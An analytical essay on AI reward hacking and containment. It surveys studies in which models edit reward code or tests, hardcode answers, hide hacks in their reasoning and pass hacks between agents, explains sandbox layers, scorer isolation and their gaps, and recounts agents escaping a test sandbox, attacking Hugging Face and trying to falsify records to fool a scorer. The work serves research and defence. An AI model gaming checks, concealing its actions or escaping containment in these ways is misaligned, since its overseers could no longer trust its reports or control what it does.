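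In 2024, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested whether learning mild exploits leads a language model to worse ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In a final task outside the training, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed a test that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The difference is good evidence that the earlier training carried over to the final task, but a model that consistently aimed for reward, and understood that it could edit the code, would have done so more often than once in about 730 trials.

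### Test files within reach

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes and could read and change everything in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution file, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers counted an agent as reward hacking if it hardcoded the expected answers into its solution or altered the tests to make them pass. They put "heuristic" solutions, which use a shortcut that works only for some inputs, in a separate category.

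Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. The numbers of solutions in the main categories were as follows.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
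| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On an ambiguous problem, a correct program can fail, and copying the expected answers may be the only way to pass. An agent that thinks the user wants passing tests would copy them, and so would an agent that wants the score. The high rates on those nine problems are therefore weak evidence of which goal the agents had. On the clear problems, agents could pass honestly, and few cheated outright.

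Gemini also deleted the test script on 3.4 percent of the clear problems, after its solution had passed. The solutions were correct, so deleting the script gained it nothing. Gabor and colleagues think training had taught Gemini to tidy up test files it had written itself. This is the study's most convincing example of a habit, but a detector for changes to test files would flag it as cheating.

The researchers compared several detectors, including hidden tests. For each problem, they had held back 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On inspection, seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also failed to catch three of Claude's heuristic solutions, which passed every test. Some of Claude's hardcoded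 solutions failed even the visible tests, so researchers who examine only successful runs would miss them.

A language model that read the problem and the finished solution did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. Across all the solutions from Codex and Claude, it missed 2 of 12 hacks, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. Twelve hacks is a small sample, and people mostly reviewed solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that fooled every detector would probably have been counted as honest.

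Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a single harness and found no clear overall change in hacking over time. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but this may be because they now hack only on problems harder than those in the test.

### Planted shortcuts

*EvilGenie* needed people or models to decide what counted as a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the shortcuts themselves, so a program can detect whenever an agent uses one. Their agents play text games such as Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, and have access to a mock file system. The file system can contain a file with the answer, game code with an exploitable bug, a file with an opponent's private instructions, or a file whose contents the game adds to the opponent's input.

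The researchers tested twelve models, each in runs of three games. On average, the models exploited a bug in 34.8 percent of runs where one was available, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, opened the answer file in 12.7 percent and altered the opponent's input in 3.8 percent. A model's rate for one shortcut poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but opened the answer file in only 10 percent.

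Whether opening a file is cheating depends on the agent's permissions. The prompts stated that agents had access to the user's files and that looking at files did not use up a turn, but did not specify which files were off limits. In one Wordle experiment, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run when they had to find it. A model could reasonably interpret being given the location as permission to look.

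That excuse does not hold in some transcripts, because the model recognized that it would be breaking the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forbids putting a larger disk on a smaller one, OpenAI's o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily". In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that exploiting the bug would break the rules, but kept looking for where the game stored the answer.

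Most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. This fits the earlier refund assistant calculation, where editing the record became the better choice as refunds became less likely to succeed. The pattern suggests that the models were trying to win, since a habit of opening files would not obviously depend on the number of guesses.

In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. Once a model had opened the answer file, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues interpret this as deliberate exploitation. The models could equally have been continuing a pattern in their input, as language models tend to do. A model might also have inferred that opening the file was allowed because no one had objected the first time.

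### Changes that agents pass on

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their own harness. In each round, the system proposes changes to the code, runs the new version on some tasks and decides whether to keep it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines published records from four such systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspace but not their harness. The paper defines harness tampering as a change that makes a version look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule about how the system should produce, record or use results. In its opening example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the system saves it.

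| System | Rounds with at least one suspected case |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged these cases. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted tampering edits and harmless edits in real code changes. The model flagged 74.9 percent of the tampering edits and 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have about a 48 percent chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary ones probably cause fewer false alarms, but the percentages in the table are still rough.

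The final best agents contained an average of 5.2 suspected changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these had entered in the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100. A system that keeps high-scoring versions will keep a change that inflates the score, even if the model wasn't trying to raise the score when it wrote the change. A change could also survive without raising the score because it was in a version that did well for other reasons, much as the heart's thumping survived along with its pumping. The audit can't separate these cases because it deliberately labels changes without considering intent or benefit.

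### Instructions that permit or forbid hacking

The most direct way to find out whether an agent misunderstood its user is to change its instructions. Roth and colleagues told agents simply to win, to win while following the rules, or to win without any hacks or unintended behavior. All five models they tested hacked less as the instructions became stricter, so some of the hacking probably came from unclear instructions about what was allowed. But some hacking continued even under the strictest instructions. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini hacked less when the prompt said that their existence depended on winning than when it simply told them to win, which would be surprising if they wanted to win at any cost.

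In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on programming problems and varied the instructions about hacking. The program that tested the solutions also loaded files the model had supplied, and the prompt described three ways to exploit this: ending the test run before any answer was checked, returning an object that counted as equal to every answer, and changing how the program reported failures. Depending on the version, the prompt then asked the model to hack, permitted hacking, was neutral about it, forbade it, or said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it contained one of these exploits, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter test that the exploits could not affect.

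All four models learned to hack under all five versions of the prompt. The two prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but had a much larger effect on what some models wrote in their reasoning. The next table gives the percentage of hacks that a model openly described in its reasoning, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Asked to hack | Permitted | No position | Forbidden | Called misaligned |
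|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

In the remaining cases, the reasoning either omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate. The smaller Qwen model sometimes described its hack as a way to prevent hacking. When Hu and colleagues asked it general questions about the same exploits, it still identified them as reward hacks.

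These models very likely understood the explicit ban. But the experiment doesn't show that they had a goal about the score, because training directly rewarded any code that passed, which is enough to produce a habit of writing such code. The reward did not favor concealment, so it is less clear why some models hid what they were doing. They may have learned separately to write code that passes and to write reasoning that suits the prompt.

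Hu and colleagues took their five prompts from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained a model on some of the coding tasks it used for its own products. The model learned to hack, and then misbehaved in other settings, for example by trying to sabotage code. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but did not misbehave in those other settings.

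Rewarding the same act can therefore teach an assistant different things, depending on its instructions. An assistant rewarded for editing rows with the shop's permission may learn only to edit rows. If it earns the same reward for editing them against an explicit rule, it may also learn that it can ignore the shop's rules. Counting the edited rows would not reveal this difference.

### Hacks that spread between agents

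Hu and colleagues next tested whether agents could learn to hack from each other. They showed new models code from agents that had learned to hack, presented as a teammate's solutions to other problems. All of these solutions had passed the ordinary tests. After seeing ten examples from an agent that mostly changed how failures were reported, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9 percent of its solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent.

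These models had not been through the training that produced the hacks. They may have been copying what seemed to be normal practice in the project, particularly since this hack is a file that looks like ordinary test setup. Code that just ended the test run looked less useful and spread less, with Claude Opus 4.7 hacking in only 18.6 percent of its solutions. But copying doesn't fully explain the hacking. In a further test, GPT-5.5 saw ten examples from the agent that changed how failures were reported. Whenever its first solution failed, it received the error report, and it then hacked in 24.9 percent of those cases. Failure seems to have made it more likely to use an example it had previously ignored.

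Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for a rare hack to spread along a chain of agents, where each agent learns from the previous one's passing solutions. On average, each step multiplies the share of hacks by about

*R = k · θ / u*,

where *k* is the number of examples, *θ* is the chance that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example among them, and *u* is its success rate when it sees none. With five examples, a *θ* of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.4, *R* is 1.25 and hacking spreads. If the tasks are easier and the success rate is 0.8, *R* falls to about 0.63 and hacking dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the hacked ones. Nothing in the formula refers to what the agents want, so hacking can spread even if none of them has a goal about the score.

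Records of passed tests also misled agents that did no hacking themselves. Hu and colleagues asked some models to get correct solutions at low cost by assigning each task to one of four coding agents. Several chose a hacking agent more often than an honest version of the same agent, because the hacking agent's test results looked better. Other models decided whether to accept finished code, and most of them accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

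### Several sensors for one outcome

An agent can falsify a scorer's inputs without changing the scorer itself. Using several sensors doesn't help if the agent falsifies them all. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model's internal activity can still reveal the truth when every sensor reports success. This is a version of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than just what would look right to people.

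"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" presents four datasets and does not train an agent to tamper. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detection methods never see. In one dataset, the texts are short programs about a diamond in a vault, and three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other changes to the vault fake the other two measurements. In 40 percent of the harder training examples, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10 percent, all three are positive but the diamond is missing, so one in five of the harder examples with three positive measurements has no diamond.

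Another dataset is closer to Ana's refund. In each story, an AI has to earn a certain profit, and an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and reviews the transactions. In some stories, the AI instead plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a fake copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the dataset's ground truth is GPT-4's judgement about stories it made up.

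The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. To predict them well, the model may have to infer whether the diamond is there and whether someone has interfered with the sensors. The researchers then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to detect whether the diamond is there.

Researchers can train the probe only on simple examples where they are confident that nobody has tampered with the sensors. In those examples, the diamond is present exactly when all the sensors are positive. The probe may therefore learn "the sensors are positive" instead of "the diamond is there". In that case, the detector would have the distality problem too.

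Roger and colleagues tried several ways around this. One removes information about whether all the sensors are positive from the model's activity, so the probe has to rely on something else. Another trains the probe on cases where the sensors disagree, since disagreement may be a sign of tampering that only partly worked. They score each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so do the sensor readings, since they are positive in both cases.

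On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close the methods came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, looking for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. The same approach helped somewhat on a third dataset, about changes to text. On the fourth, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method did much better than the baselines. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem that developers would soon face.

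*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes and estimates the probability that the output is a reward hack. The monitor learns from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one used as a control. It therefore needs examples already known to be hacks, whereas Roger and colleagues assume that nobody knows which of the difficult cases involve tampering.

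The monitor also misses failures that involve no hacking. If the assistant honestly sends Ana's refund and her bank returns it, there is no hack to detect, but Ana still doesn't have her money. A probe for whether she has it would be more useful to the shop, provided the model had that information. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model represents the outcome, not that it has a goal about it. If developers used the probe's output as a reward, the probe would become another sensor, and training could favor internal activity that produces a false reading.

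### What a planted opportunity can show

When an agent takes a shortcut that researchers planted, they learn that it can do so and sometimes will. If changing one condition changes the behavior, they also learn something about the cause. A run in which the agent doesn't take the shortcut is much harder to interpret, because the agent may not have found it, may not have known how to use it, or may have suspected a test.

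An agent may also look safe because it has misunderstood the situation. One of Çağatan and Zhao's grids tests whether an agent will avoid being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score there because it walked straight into the shutdown tile, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

The number of runs also limits what researchers can conclude from a clean record. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file in the 55 runs by Roth and colleagues in which one was available. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. It exploited planted bugs in 28 percent of runs, so its clean record with the answer file didn't carry over even to another shortcut in the same set of games. Whether it would carry over to a refunds table is unknown. Reading the answer to a word puzzle also harms nobody, so an agent that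 does it may still refuse to forge a payment. Researchers can avoid some of this artificiality by rerunning transcripts of real incidents with a detail changed.

None of these experiments both removed the benefit of a hack and forbade it for the same agent. The shop could do this in a simulated trial where the payment always fails. In one version, only a "processed" row would earn a point. In the other, an honest report of the failure would earn the same point, so an assistant that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer forging the row. The shop could run each version with and without a rule against editing the table. An assistant that forged the row only when honesty earned no point, whether or not the rule was present, would probably have a goal about the score. One that forged the row only without the rule may have misunderstood what the shop wanted, or may have feared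 a penalty. If an assistant forged rows under all four conditions, habit would be the most likely explanation. If it always reported the failure, even when this earned no point, the shop would have some evidence that it cared about Ana's money, or at least about telling the truth.

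## Engineering measurements: what a sandbox restricts and what it leaves open

A trial like this takes time, and the assistant may behave differently in a case the shop didn't stage. The shop can also limit what the assistant is able to do, whatever its goal. A sandbox does this by putting the programs the assistant starts under rules they can't change.

### The layers of a sandbox

Linux offers several ways to restrict a program, and most sandboxes combine them. A namespace gives a program a private version of some part of the system, such as the network or the list of running processes. *GlucoAgent* (2026) describes a blood-sugar forecasting system that runs each program in new namespaces with an empty network, so the program has no connection to use. The program can access one case file, a scratch folder, a fixed copy of Python and basic system files. The sandbox does not contain the correct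 answers, the evaluation harness or any credentials (such as passwords and API keys), so it needs no rules to restrict access to them.

Each program there is also limited to 8 seconds of running time, 512 MiB of address space, 64 open files and 1 MiB for each file it writes. These limits keep a faulty program from using up the machine's resources, but don't restrict what it does in those 8 seconds.

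A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse certain system calls. Rules about network addresses are harder to enforce this way, because the address is in the program's memory and the program could change it between the check and the connection. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) solves this with a supervisor outside the sandbox, which copies the address, checks the copy, and uses the copy to make the connection itself.

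Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, enforces rules about paths, the locations of files and folders. A program declares which folders it needs and what it may do in each. The kernel then refuses other file access, both to that program and to any program it starts. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which a coding agent can't open even its own workspace directly. It has to request each file from a separate program, the broker, which records every read and write.

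All these layers depend on the same kernel as the rest of the computer, so a bug in it could defeat them. A user-mode kernel such as gVisor handles most system calls itself, so the sandboxed program has much less contact with the real kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a program would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host computer. Wang and Zheng still recommend microVMs for hostile programs on machines that several customers share.

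Capable models have already escaped weak or misconfigured sandboxes. In response, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) runs the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the agent's rules in another, with hardware protection separating both from the host's operating system. An agent that took over its entire virtual machine would still have to send every file and network request through the second one.

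A network allowlist names the addresses a program may contact. *Flowsh* (2026) gives its sandbox no direct connection to the outside and sends all traffic through a proxy, which forwards only permitted requests. If the proxy can read the requests, its rules can also cover the path on a site and the request method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) needed rules this detailed when they trained teams of agents in 147 environments. In one set of coding tasks, they removed the published solutions from the projects' histories, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub, a site that hosts code. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking GitHub alone would not have been enough for some tasks, because public software registries that the agents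 needed also carried later versions of the same code.

The last layer keeps credentials out of the sandbox. In Airlock, the agent has only fake keys, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved addresses. The agent can't copy a real key, but it can still use one in any request the rules allow.

### Where the rules apply

A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the sandbox in Anthropic's coding agent covers most shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools run outside it and follow separate permission rules, and some add-ons run with the user's full access.

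*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares three coding agents in a mode that skips the usual approvals. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI still refused to write outside the workspace, but a shell command could write there in all three agents. Codex's default mode avoids this gap with a kernel-enforced sandbox.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in four general-purpose assistants that work with a user's files and accounts. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. An operating system would normally separate the two, so that an attacker who took over the message-processing code could not switch off the file access controls.

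### One specification, clause by clause

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, give a formal specification for the sandbox in which they train shell agents. Let *P* be the process that runs a command, together with every process it starts. Let *W* be the workspace, *S* a fixed list of system folders and *T* a time limit. The sandbox guarantees that

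*writes(P) ⊆ W*,  *reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ S*,  *net(P) = ∅*,  *time(P) ≤ T*.

| Clause | What it guarantees | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | No file outside the workspace changes | Landlock | Deleting or falsifying files in the workspace |
| Reads | The command reads files only in the workspace and the listed folders | Landlock | Reading an answer that someone left in one of those folders |
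| Network | The command makes no outside connection | An empty network namespace | Returning information in the command's output |
| Time | Every process the command started ends by the limit | A watchdog process outside the sandbox | Anything the other clauses allow within the limit |

The launcher creates the process without a network, prevents it from gaining further privileges, installs the Landlock rules, moves into the workspace, and then runs the agent's command. The command runs last because it could otherwise do damage before the rules were in place. A separate filter rejects some commands in advance, such as those that delete whole folders, because the write clause would allow them inside the workspace.

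The network clause restricts only *P*. The model that wrote the command usually runs outside the sandbox and receives the command's output. If the harness also gives the model an email tool, the model can read a file with a sandboxed command and then email its contents to anyone. The specification would still hold, since *P* never used the network.

Su and Wen set *T*, the time limit for each command, to 10 seconds and allow an agent six steps, so a run could execute commands for up to about a minute. Processes end when their command does, but files in the workspace carry over and can affect later commands.

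### Costs, compatibility and use

Agents often run many short commands, so a sandbox's startup time matters. Wang and Zheng compare their system with several others.

| Sandbox | Main mechanism | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock, a system-call filter and a supervisor | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | Namespaces and a system-call filter | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 100 ms |
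| gVisor | User-mode kernel | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | Container (namespaces and a packaged file system) | 300 ms |

If an assistant ran 200 commands, each in a new sandbox, starting the sandboxes would take about 1.2 seconds with the fastest of these and a minute with the slowest. These figures are only a rough guide, because Wang and Zheng built Sandlock and report detailed benchmarks only for it and ordinary Docker, on a single workstation.

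In those benchmarks, a database server handled 75,200 writes per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. Inside Docker, it ran at about 76 percent of the unrestricted speed. When Sandlock's supervisor has to check every network message, a round trip takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay would hardly affect an agent, since a single call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

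Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node and two common build and test tools in Sandlock, and all four worked without changes once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of what the sandbox should allow or refuse, and all ten gave the right result. This shows the rules work in ordinary cases, but ten checks by a system's own designers are weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

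Stronger separation reduces performance more. With Airlock, performance fell by less than 15 percent for small network messages and file operations, but network throughput fell by 51 to 70 percent. Abdollahi and colleagues estimated these losses on a development board because no commercial processor yet had the hardware features the design requires.

This overhead seems modest, yet many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60 percent had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking and about having to set up their tools again.

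Prasakis calls the survey informal. Respondents came through personal contacts, a startup community and university forums, and a third worked in security, so sandboxes may be rarer among users in general. Some respondents may also have used a sandbox without knowing it, since 26 of the 68 used Codex.

### A policy for the refund assistant

The shop could give the assistant the following policy for Ana's case:

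- **Writes:** only in a folder for this case.
- **Reads:** that folder, Ana's order and the program files the assistant needs.
- **Network:** refund requests and status queries to the payment company, and messages to Ana through the shop's mail service.
- **Time:** ten minutes.
- **Credentials:** the proxy holds the payment key and the mail password.

The ledger is outside the case folder, and a separate program updates it from the payment company's log. The next table applies the policy to eight things the assistant might try.

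| What the assistant tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Ana as refunded in the ledger | Blocked | The write rule |
| Read another customer's order | Blocked | The read rule |
| Copy the payment key | Fails | The key is not in the sandbox |
| Send Ana's details to an unlisted website | Blocked | The network rule |
| Refund forty euros to Ana's account | Allowed | Permitted request |
| Refund forty euros to a mistyped account number | Allowed | Permitted request |
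| Tell Ana truthfully that the transfer bounced | Allowed | Permitted message |
| Tell Ana that the money arrived, although the transfer bounced | Allowed | Permitted message |

This is a good policy. It prevents the forged ledger row from the earlier examples, and a stolen payment key would be worse than one failed refund. But it treats the last two messages identically, because both go to the same person through the same mail service and differ only in their words and whether those words are true. The rules cover files, addresses and time, but not people or what they will believe, so an allowed message can still mislead Ana.

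A stricter allowlist would not fix this, because blocking the false message by its address would also block the true one. The shop could instead stop the assistant from writing messages, so that it could no longer invent an arrival, and have a separate program send Ana a fixed text based on the payment company's current status. But the program would still send Ana good news in the days between the "succeeded" status and the return of the transfer, because it also checks a record.

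Splitting the assistant into several processes helps when a customer's email contains instructions meant to hijack it, such as a request to send the refund elsewhere. With Sandlock, the shop could let one process read emails but not use the network, and let another make payments but not read emails. If an email hijacked the first process, that process couldn't make a payment itself. But it still has to pass something to the second, perhaps an account number, and Wang and Zheng point out that the sandbox doesn't check that content.

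Abdollahi and colleagues also state Airlock's limits explicitly. They don't guarantee that an agent's output is correct or that the agent won't misuse services it has permission to use. Both exclusions apply to the false message to Ana.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Isolation can also keep an agent from tampering with its own score. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 60 tasks, each with a list of grading criteria that the agent never sees. Another model grades the work by reading the transcript and running the code in the container where the agent worked, so the agent could have left something there to influence the grader.

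The harness therefore copies the rubric in only after the agent's turn ends, and stops any processes the agent left running. It takes the grade directly from the grader's output, because the agent could have modified a saved file. It also compares the grader program with the official release and records signs of tampering, such as a reward file that existed before grading. The grader ignores any instruction files the agent left in the workspace.

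Zarov and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, so the agents could rewrite almost any file, including the tools that check for changes. The reference answers therefore stay on a separate server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only for grading. The server also compares a list of the sandbox's important files with one from the start of the session. Tools inside the sandbox produce that list, so it is another sensor the agent could in principle falsify. As a further check, a log outside the sandbox records every command.

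Even a scorer on another computer can reveal answers in its replies. The audit found that 60 of the environments had given agents some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback. One listed every hidden test by name after a failed attempt. Zarov and colleagues fixed this by limiting the feedback to scores, counts and whether the answer was correct.

They also decided not to cancel grading whenever a protective layer around the agent's program failed, because an agent could otherwise have avoided a bad grade by breaking the layer.

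### Signed records of actions

A scorer that reads only the end state has no record of how the agent reached it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses this with records that the agent can't alter. A digital signature is a code computed from a record with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the record. In Ghosh's system, a program on a network the agent can't reach holds the key and signs each command and network request before it takes effect. After the run, a separate program with no network access calculates the reward from the signed records and the final state of the services involved.

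In one task, the agent had to replace a leaked key for a billing service without opening two locations that held other services' secrets. Three Claude models attempted it eight times each, and in 11 of the 24 runs the agent opened a forbidden file. A check of the final state would have missed this. The signed records showed that agents had searched the whole project for the leaked key, often to make sure no copy remained. Some hid the forbidden file's contents from the search output, but the search had already opened the file.

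Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the rule at the point where agents tended to break it and explained that hiding the output didn't make the search acceptable. No agent opened a forbidden file in another 24 runs. This suggests that many of the agents had misunderstood the rule rather than disregarded it. Ghosh couldn't have learned this from the records alone, because they contain only what each agent did. Ghosh can't tell whether the paragraph's position or its wording changed the agents' behavior.

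Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs scripted cheats and honest solutions through its scorer. Across the two main tasks, all 40 cheats had to score 0 and all four honest solutions had to score 1. These runs exposed mistakes, including an early version of the scorer that gave full marks to a cheat that hid the new key in a file by writing it backwards. The scorer also has a known gap that would matter to Ana. It checks only certain fixed lines of the agent's final report, so a false statement elsewhere does not lower the agent's score.

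For Ana's refund, a signed record could prove that the assistant requested forty euros, that the payment company replied "succeeded" and that the assistant then sent a particular message. This would settle a later dispute about what the assistant did. But the signature only shows that the record hasn't been altered. If Ana's bank returns the transfer a week later, the record of the "succeeded" reply will still be authentic even though she doesn't have the money.

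### Agents that ended their own sessions

Zarov and colleagues also found agents that interfered with the platform instead of working on their task. They observed this behavior in 25 environments, and in 23 of 146 sessions of a capture-the-flag exercise, where participants search a computer system for a hidden piece of text, usually by breaking into the system. Some agents stopped a process that their session depended on, and others moved system files. Each action ended the agent's session. The audit found no case where an agent obtained credentials.

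This is a practical example of embedded agency. Like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, these agents were part of the world they acted on, and their commands could change the programs that ran them. The sandbox protected the computer outside it, but did not fully protect the agent from the effects of its own commands.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent protects its own code because it needs it to keep earning reward. Zarov's agents did the opposite and lost any reward they could still have earned in that session. They may not have known what the processes were for, or may have considered the platform part of the exercise, which would be reasonable when the task is to break into something. An ideal agent that knew how its session worked would have avoided these actions under almost any goal, so the incidents are better evidence of how the agents understood their surroundings than of what they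 wanted.

### Why containment says nothing about the goal

Su and Wen's guarantee holds for every command that their filter accepts, regardless of which program wrote it or why. The main appeal of containment is that the shop can keep the assistant out of the ledger without knowing its goals, as long as the kernel has no serious bugs and the rules are correct. The 2026 measurements suggest that such protection has low enough overhead for everyday use, but they provide much less evidence about how it would hold up against a capable agent trying to escape.

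For the same reason, we can't infer the assistant's goal from the measurements. Wang and Zheng's ten checks would have had the same results if a careful employee, a thief or a random-number generator had chosen the same commands.

A sandbox can even hide a difference between assistants. Before, an unbroken run of passes on the record check was evidence that the shop had the record-editing assistant. Once the sandbox stops that assistant from editing the ledger, it has to pay Ana to get the same record. It then passes exactly as often as the assistant that cares about her money, so even an unbroken run of passes no longer helps to tell the two apart.

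A log of blocked attempts would help if the assistant tried to edit the ledger, but an empty log is weak evidence because an assistant that knows the edit will fail has no reason to try. The two assistants could still behave differently when a transfer bounces and one of them has to write to Ana, since the policy allows both the true message and the false one.

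## Incident reports: agents that worked on the scorer instead of the task

What agents do when their sandbox fails is evidence about their goals. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own accounts and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety lab Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

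### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a specified software vulnerability. To pass, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another route. ExploitGym's designers estimate that for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, nobody can get the flag through the specified vulnerability alone, which would leave agents with no permitted way to succeed.

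OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

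### The flag they held back

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without exploiting anything. Others soon confirmed that it worked. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had this universal cheat within four hours. Any of them could then have submitted the right flag and received full marks.

The agents held it back because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that the scorer would also read the history of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In the example of Ana's refund, OpenAI was running something like the record check, while the agents were preparing for the history check.

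The agents spent days on ways to make a computed flag look like an honestly captured one. Some tried to replace the program they were supposed to exploit, some tried to falsify the record of their actions, and some tried to interfere with the scoring. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the first place where it appeared. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents tried to score well by reasoning about how the test was scored, but they got it wrong, and their scores did not improve.

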